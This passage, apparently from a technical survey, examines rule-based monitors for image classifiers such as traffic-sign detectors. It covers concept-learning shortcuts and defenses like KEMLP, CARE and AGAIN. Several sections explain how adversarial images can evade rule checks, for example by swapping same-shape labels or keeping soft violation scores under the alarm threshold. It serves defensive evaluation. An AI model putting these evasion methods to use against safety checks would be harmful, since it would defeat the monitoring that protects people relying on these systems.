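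This works only if q is accurate by itself, and training the whole layer does not ensure that, because the loss depends on p. Suppose that for a normal stop sign, q gives the correct combination 0.01, a forbidden combination 0.99, and everything else 0. After division, the correct combination has probability 1 and the loss is zero, yet 1 − Z is 0.99. Training on images that obey the rules need not correct this, because the layer removes all the forbidden combinations. Ahmed and colleagues also describe a more efficient version that uses a single circuit for both q and c, so there are no unconstrained probabilities to read.

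The safer design is to train the concept detectors without the rules, calibrate them, and compute the violation score from their outputs. A constrained layer can still produce the answer that the rest of the system uses.

Semantic loss raises a milder version of the same problem. If all the training images have labels and obey the rules, it hardly changes the network. It has the most influence on unlabeled images, where real violations may go unnoticed. If these images include painted signs, the penalty pushes the network to predict that the signs are red or that they are not stop signs. Oneto and colleagues note more generally that many systems assume their constraints hold everywhere, although real environments change. Somebody has to notice when a rule needs revision, and a model that always obeys its rules cannot provide that evidence.

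### Learning concepts from answers alone

Some systems use rules in place of concept labels. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extended a probabilistic programming language so that a neural network can supply the probabilities of some facts. The program compiles a question into a circuit, computes the probability of the answer, and passes the error back through the circuit to the network.

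Their example is a game with two coins and an urn. A player wins if at least one coin shows heads or the ball drawn from the urn is red. The network sees pictures of the coins, but the training data say only whether the player won. Suppose it gives the coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for heads, and the ball is red with probability 0.5. The chance of winning is

1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96

The first coin affects the result only if the second shows tails and the ball is blue, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chance of winning therefore changes 0.4 times as much as the first coin's probability of heads. For the second coin, the factor is only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so training on a recorded win or loss mostly changes what the network learns about the first coin.

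A network can learn to read handwritten digits from pairs labeled only with their sum, and the system can then add longer numbers without more training. This greatly reduces the labeling needed, but the answers may not determine what the concepts mean.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut is a way of getting the right answers from concepts with the wrong meanings. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) give a driving example in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the network learns both concepts from images labeled only "stop" or "go". If it swaps the two concepts, its stop/go answers are still correct. But if engineers later reuse the concepts in an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the vehicle would stop for red lights and not for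 pedestrians.

| Scene | What the network reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian only | red light only | stops, correctly | **drives on** |
| red light only | pedestrian only | stops, correctly | stops needlessly |
| both | both | stops, correctly | stops, correctly |
| neither | neither | goes, correctly | goes, correctly |

The ordinary car makes no mistakes, and the rule holds for the reported concepts in all four scenes, so neither measuring the car's accuracy nor checking the rule can expose the swap.

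Swapping is only one of many possibilities. The network must output "neither" for an empty road, but it can output any of the other three combinations for each of the three scenes in which the car must stop. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every answer right, and only one of them gives the concepts their intended meanings.

Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench, a set of tasks with known shortcuts, and a program that counts the shortcuts before training. They trace shortcuts to four causes: the rules, the training data, the loss and the design of the network. For example, if the training data contain only one pair of digits with the sum 5, the pair could be read as 2 and 3 or as 1 and 4. More varied data would resolve the ambiguity. But in the two driving tasks, shortcuts remain even if the data cover every combination of concepts. After testing several kinds of model, including purely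 neural ones, they concluded that learning good concepts is far from solved.

Trained networks do learn these shortcuts, as in the 2025 experiment with pairs of zeros and ones. Work from 2026 mostly tries to describe which rules allow them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether a set of rules permits exactly one assignment of meanings, and traces any extra assignments to symmetries. For example, if a rule fixes only the difference modulo 4 between two digits from 0 to 3, then adding 1 to every digit, with 3 becoming 0, changes no answer. The paper shows that such rotations can remain possible even when the rules connect all the concepts and exclude simple swaps. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) stresses that the error appears only in later tasks that reuse the concepts.

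A shortcut can make a monitor's explanation wrong without affecting its alarms. Suppose a network learned "red" and "octagon" only through the stop-sign rule and swapped them. Since "red and octagon" is symmetric, a blue stop sign still violates the rule. The output called "red" is high because it actually detects octagons, and the output called "octagon" is low because it detects red. The monitor correctly raises an alarm but reports that the sign has the wrong shape, and the AUROC would be perfect despite this error. A second rule that treats the two concepts differently, such as "a yield sign is red", would rule out the swap, because yield signs are not octagons.

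### Concept labels and honest uncertainty

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, labeling the concepts is the only general way to be sure of avoiding shortcuts. Partial labels help but may not be enough. If every image in the driving example also had a label for "pedestrian", the 27 possibilities would shrink to four. "Red light" would still be ambiguous whenever a pedestrian is present, because the car has to stop either way. Training on the emergency vehicle's decisions as well would have the same effect, since those decisions depend only on pedestrians.

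The researchers also list ways to make shortcuts less likely, such as training on several tasks at once or requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts. Most monitors in the earlier sections already train on concept labels, so shortcuts are less of a problem for them.

Without concept labels, the network should at least be uncertain about the concepts. In their work on conformal sets, Bortolotti and colleagues note that models often predict labels accurately while being confident in the wrong concepts. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* describes the ideal as spreading probability evenly over all the concept combinations that fit the data equally well. For a scene with a pedestrian, "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both" would each get 1/3. The probability of "pedestrian" would then be 2/3, which is a good reason for an emergency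 vehicle to slow down.

As in the traffic light example, a model with independent concepts cannot represent this and would give "pedestrian or red light" a probability of only 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* describes two alternatives. BEARS trains several concept networks with a term that pushes their predictions apart, so the predictions differ where the data don't determine a concept's meaning. NeSy-DM uses a diffusion model that can represent dependencies between concepts. Both can show that a concept is unreliable, but neither can determine which meaning is right.

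Conformal sets provide another warning, but calibrating them requires some concept labels. If a detector had swapped two concepts, it would assign very low probabilities to the correct values in the calibration images. The threshold would then be so loose that most sets would contain both "present" and "absent". Such sets would not be misleading, but they would be useless for checking a rule.

### The methods side by side

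| Method | When the rules act | Labels needed | Can the outputs break a rule? | Output for a new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checking | after training, on each image | concepts | yes, and this raises the alarm | violation score and the broken rules |
| Semantic loss | during training | some task or concept labels; none for the penalty | yes, but less often | ordinary concept probabilities |
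| Logic tensor networks | during training, and afterward if a user evaluates a formula | some facts about objects | yes | truth value of any formula, including ones about relations |
| DeepProbLog | during training and prediction | answers; concept labels are optional | answers always follow from the concepts, which may themselves be wrong | probability of an answer |
| Semantic probabilistic layers | during training and prediction | the combinations to predict | no | probabilities of the permitted combinations |

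## Rule checks against deliberately altered images

The detector errors discussed so far were accidents. An attacker instead searches for a small change to an image that causes a chosen error, such as the label "Keep Right" for a stop sign. Rules should make this harder. If only the label changes, the other detectors still find a red octagon. A Keep Right sign is a blue circle, so the check raises an alarm. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that the attacker has to fool several detectors at once and make their wrong answers agree with the rules.

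### What the 43 traffic-sign rules leave open

An attacker who can set the type, color and shape outputs can produce any of the 43 combinations the rules permit. One is correct, and the other 42 cover every other type of sign, so the rules don't exclude any wrong label.

If the attacker controls only the type classifier, the protection depends on the sign. No other German sign is a red octagon, so any wrong label for a stop sign breaks a rule. But Keep Right and Keep Left are both blue circles, so swapping them breaks no rule. Speed limits of 30 and 120 also share a color and shape. Detectors for arrows and digits could catch these swaps, but they would also cause more false alarms.

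An attacker can also replace the whole object. If somebody hangs a real Keep Right sign over a stop sign, every detector is correct and every rule holds. Only outside information, such as a map, could reveal the swap.

Soft scores can also let an altered image pass. Suppose an attacker gets the classifier to output 0.45 for "Keep Right" and 0.40 for "stop sign", without affecting the color and shape detectors. "Keep Right" is now the top label, but its rule has a violation score of at most 0.45. If the alarm threshold is 0.5 on the highest violation score, the image passes. A yes/no check on the top label would reject it. Weighting by the antecedent makes the attack even easier by lowering the score to about 0.20. Also requiring a minimum confidence, as LogicOOD does, would help.

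### How much larger the change has to be

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the extra work. Suppose k detectors respond linearly to small changes, and each flips after a change of size m in the direction to which it is most sensitive. If any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, the smallest change that flips all the detectors has size

m × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For the three traffic-sign detectors, this gives:

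| Similarity ρ | Size of change, compared with fooling one detector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 1.73 |
| −0.25 | 2.45 |

Even if the directions are unrelated, fooling three detectors requires a change only 1.73 times as large as fooling one, and fooling ten requires a change 3.2 times as large. Real networks are not linear, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but extra detectors probably make an attack harder without making it impossible.

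A shared encoder can remove even this advantage. If an attacker shifts the features of a stop sign toward those of a Keep Right sign, the outputs for type, color and shape may all change together and still satisfy the rules. Heads on a shared encoder made a poor rule check even without an attack.

### Rejecting images that break the rules

It matters whether the attacker has the real network or only a substitute trained on similar data, and whether the attacker knows the rules. An attacker who knows the rules can search for a change to the image that produces the wrong label while keeping the violation score low.

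Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested both kinds of knowledge. In their system, a single network predicts all the concepts. The system uses the product version of fuzzy logic to score how much the predictions violate each rule, and rejects an image if the total score passes a threshold. They set the threshold to reject no more than about 10% of ordinary validation images.

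With separate yes/no outputs, an attacker could satisfy every implication by pushing all the antecedents toward 0. To prevent this, the researchers also added rules requiring at least one class to be present.

The table shows results for seven kinds of animal, with 26 other concepts such as "mammal" and "lays eggs". Each number is the percentage of images handled correctly. Rejecting an image counts as correct if the image was altered and wrong otherwise. Neural Rejection is a defense that uses no rules and rejects images whose features are far from those of the training data.

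| System | Unaltered images | Attacker has a substitute network, no rules | Real network, no rules | Real network and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 98.6 | 51.2 | 21.9 | 25.6 |
| Rule check | 92.7 | 88.9 | 36.8 | 39.3 |
| Rules in training | 99.1 | 76.7 | 51.1 | 31.7 |
| Rules in training + rule check | 93.2 | 98.3 | 66.6 | 60.7 |
| Neural Rejection | 98.6 | 91.0 | 38.3 | 37.3 |

The rule check works well against the least informed attacker but much less well against one who has the real network. Surprisingly, knowing the rules made little difference to the attacker's success against the rule check alone. The attack in the fourth column, a strong general method, pushes the network toward very confident mistakes. Melacci and colleagues found that it often produced images for which the network's outputs were wrong but consistent with each other.

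This also means that the rule-aware attack is not a worst case. With only the last layer retrained, using rules in training, the system handled 47.8% of images correctly under the general attack and 56.8% under the rule-aware attack. An attack that combined the stronger search method with knowledge of the rules would probably do more damage than either attack alone.

Adding the rule check to the undefended network lowered the score on unaltered images from 98.6 to 92.7, so the check rejected between 5.9% and 7.3% of them. Neural Rejection rejected at most 1.4%. The two defenses look about equally strong against informed attackers, but a fair comparison would set both to the same false-alarm rate, which would probably favor Neural Rejection.

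Looser rules gave less protection. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the rules mostly link 100 classes to 20 broader ones. The rule check raised the score only from 29.0 to 31.1 against the attacker with full knowledge. The model often assigned an altered image both a wrong class and the broader class that matched it, which broke no rule.

### Correcting the label instead of raising an alarm

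*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a pipeline, KEMLP, that uses rules to override a classifier when it mislabels a deliberately altered image. KEMLP gives each detector a weight and chooses the label that satisfies the most heavily weighted rules.

The direction of a rule matters here. Suppose an altered stop sign gets the answer "not a stop sign" from the main classifier, which has a weight of 2, while a detector with a weight of 3 correctly finds an octagon. The rule "stop sign implies octagon" holds whether or not the sign is a stop sign, so it can't change the answer. The reverse rule, "octagon implies stop sign", fails if the answer is "not a stop sign". It gives "stop sign" a probability of

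e³/(e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73

and the pipeline corrects the mistake. A system therefore needs rules in the reverse direction to recover a sign that the classifier missed, although the usual direction is enough to veto a false "stop sign".

The researchers tested KEMLP on 12 types of German traffic sign. For the physical attacks, they replaced the German stop signs with American ones. The attacker knew everything about the main classifier but did not target the other detectors.

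| Attack | Main classifier: accuracy | KEMLP: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Pixel values change by up to 8 out of 255 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Pixel values change by up to 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Physical attack on stop signs | 5% | 87.5% |

The physical result is impressive but may rest on as few as 40 images, since all the accuracies in that test are multiples of 2.5%. Gürel and colleagues also report gains when attacks target a network trained to imitate the whole pipeline. Such attacks are closer to what an informed attacker would do, though the imitation may miss weaknesses of the original.

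They prove that KEMLP becomes more accurate as it gains detectors. In a simple case with n detectors for each direction of rule, accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is how often a detector fires when it should and ε is how often it fires when it shouldn't. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 51% for n = 1 and 97% for n = 5. The proof assumes that, for a given class, the detectors err independently even on altered images. An informed attacker tries to break exactly this assumption. If one change fools all five detectors together, they are worth no more than one.

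### Guarantees for small changes

A certificate covers every possible change up to a certain size, so it holds regardless of what the attacker knows. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* took the first step toward such guarantees for systems that combine detectors with rules, and Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to larger problems.

Their system, CARE, connects a classifier and concept detectors through a Markov logic network, which a second neural network approximates to save time. To certify an image, they add random noise to many copies and record the label the whole system gives each one. If the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, the majority label cannot change within a distance of

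R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.64.

The table gives the share of test cases with a correct label that is certain to survive a change of the stated size.

| Data | Size of change | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals | distance 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
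| Images of words | distance 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| German traffic signs | distance 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| PDF malware | 7 features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

The gains are large except on traffic signs, where the earlier method was already strong. But the certified distances are much smaller than the changes made by physical tampering. In a color image with values from 0 to 1, turning a 5 × 5 pixel patch from black to white changes the image by a distance of √75, or about 8.7. A distance of 0.4, spread evenly over a 32 × 32 pixel color image, changes each value by less than 2 out of 255. The certificate also applies to the label, so it doesn't guarantee that an alarm will go off when somebody makes a larger change.

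### Repairing concepts with AGAIN

*Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different attack, which changes the concepts a network gives as its explanation but not the class it predicts. For example, a network might still recognize a stop sign but explain its answer with "blue". The paper's system, AGAIN, repairs such explanations in three steps.

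First, it stores the rules in a factor graph, which connects each rule to the classes and concepts it involves. Each rule has a weight between 0 and 1 and specifies either that two items always occur together or that exactly one of them is true. For CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the graph has 112 concepts and 15,063 rules. The researchers derived the rules from experts' scores for how strongly each concept goes with each species.

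Second, AGAIN converts the concept probabilities to yes or no and adds up the weights of the rules that hold. It compares this sum S with the highest sum possible for the predicted class, and accepts the explanation if

exp(S) > 0.9 × exp(highest S)

Taking logarithms shows that S may fall short by at most 0.105, so breaking one extra rule with a weight of 0.8 is enough to trigger a repair.

Third, for each broken rule, AGAIN tries changing the concepts involved and keeps the change that most increases the weight of satisfied rules nearby. It then combines these changes and predicts the class again from the repaired concepts.

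Rules in this format can favor the wrong answer. Suppose the graph contains "stop sign if and only if red" and the same rule for two other red signs, all with equal weights. For a stop sign, "red" satisfies one of these rules and "not red" satisfies two, so together they favor "not red". Rules that exclude "red" for other signs have the opposite effect. The good results suggest that the two effects balance or that the software handles this differently from the published formula.

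The next table shows results on CUB under the strongest image changes tested, which were of a type not used in training. C-HMCNN is a network that enforces rules between labels.

| Method | Agreement with rules | Correct concepts | Correct species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic concept network, retrained on altered images | 39.7 | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| Melacci and colleagues | 73.7 | 80.3% | 59.2% |
| C-HMCNN | 85.0 | 83.5% | 59.4% |
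| AGAIN | 92.1 | 93.9% | 59.6% |

AGAIN directly enforces the rules used in the first column, so the share of correct concepts is the most useful measure. AGAIN also detected at least 97% of altered images while passing 98.7% of unaltered ones. Species accuracy did not improve, as expected, because the attack does not change the predicted class.

AGAIN would be a poor defense for a sign classifier because it treats the predicted class as correct. If an attacker changes the predicted class from "stop sign" to "Keep Right", changing the correct concepts "red" and "octagon" to "blue" and "circle" fits the graph better, and the explanation then supports the false label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong class leads to wrong repairs. They did not test an attacker who knows the graph. They call a change "unknown" if the defenders had not trained on it.

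### What a fair test requires

A fair test gives the attacker the rules, the alarm threshold and the weights of every detector. The attacker searches for one change to the image that both produces the wrong label and keeps the final alarm score below the threshold. Researchers should try several search methods, since a weak search can make a defense look strong. They should also state how large a change they allowed.

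They also need to report false alarms on unaltered images, because a monitor that rejects every image catches every attack. The definition of each measure matters too. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and Gopinath, 2024) found that the code of two tools for predicting classifier errors computed measures with the same names in different ways.

| Method | Did an attack target all detectors and the rule score together? | Effect on unaltered images |
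|---|---|---|
| Melacci and colleagues | yes, but with a weaker search than the best general attack | about 6–7% rejected on animals |
| KEMLP | only through an imitation of the pipeline | accuracy falls by 1.1 points on traffic signs |
| CARE | no attack needed within the certified distance | no alarm to measure |
| AGAIN | no | 1.3% flagged on birds |

Neither Kirchheim's group nor Ascárate and colleagues tested images altered to evade the check. Using a separate network for each concept should resist attacks best, but this design still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows how the check works. For traffic signs, such a test should report results separately for pairs like Keep Right and Keep Left, because the attacker can swap those labels without changing the output of the color or shape detectors.
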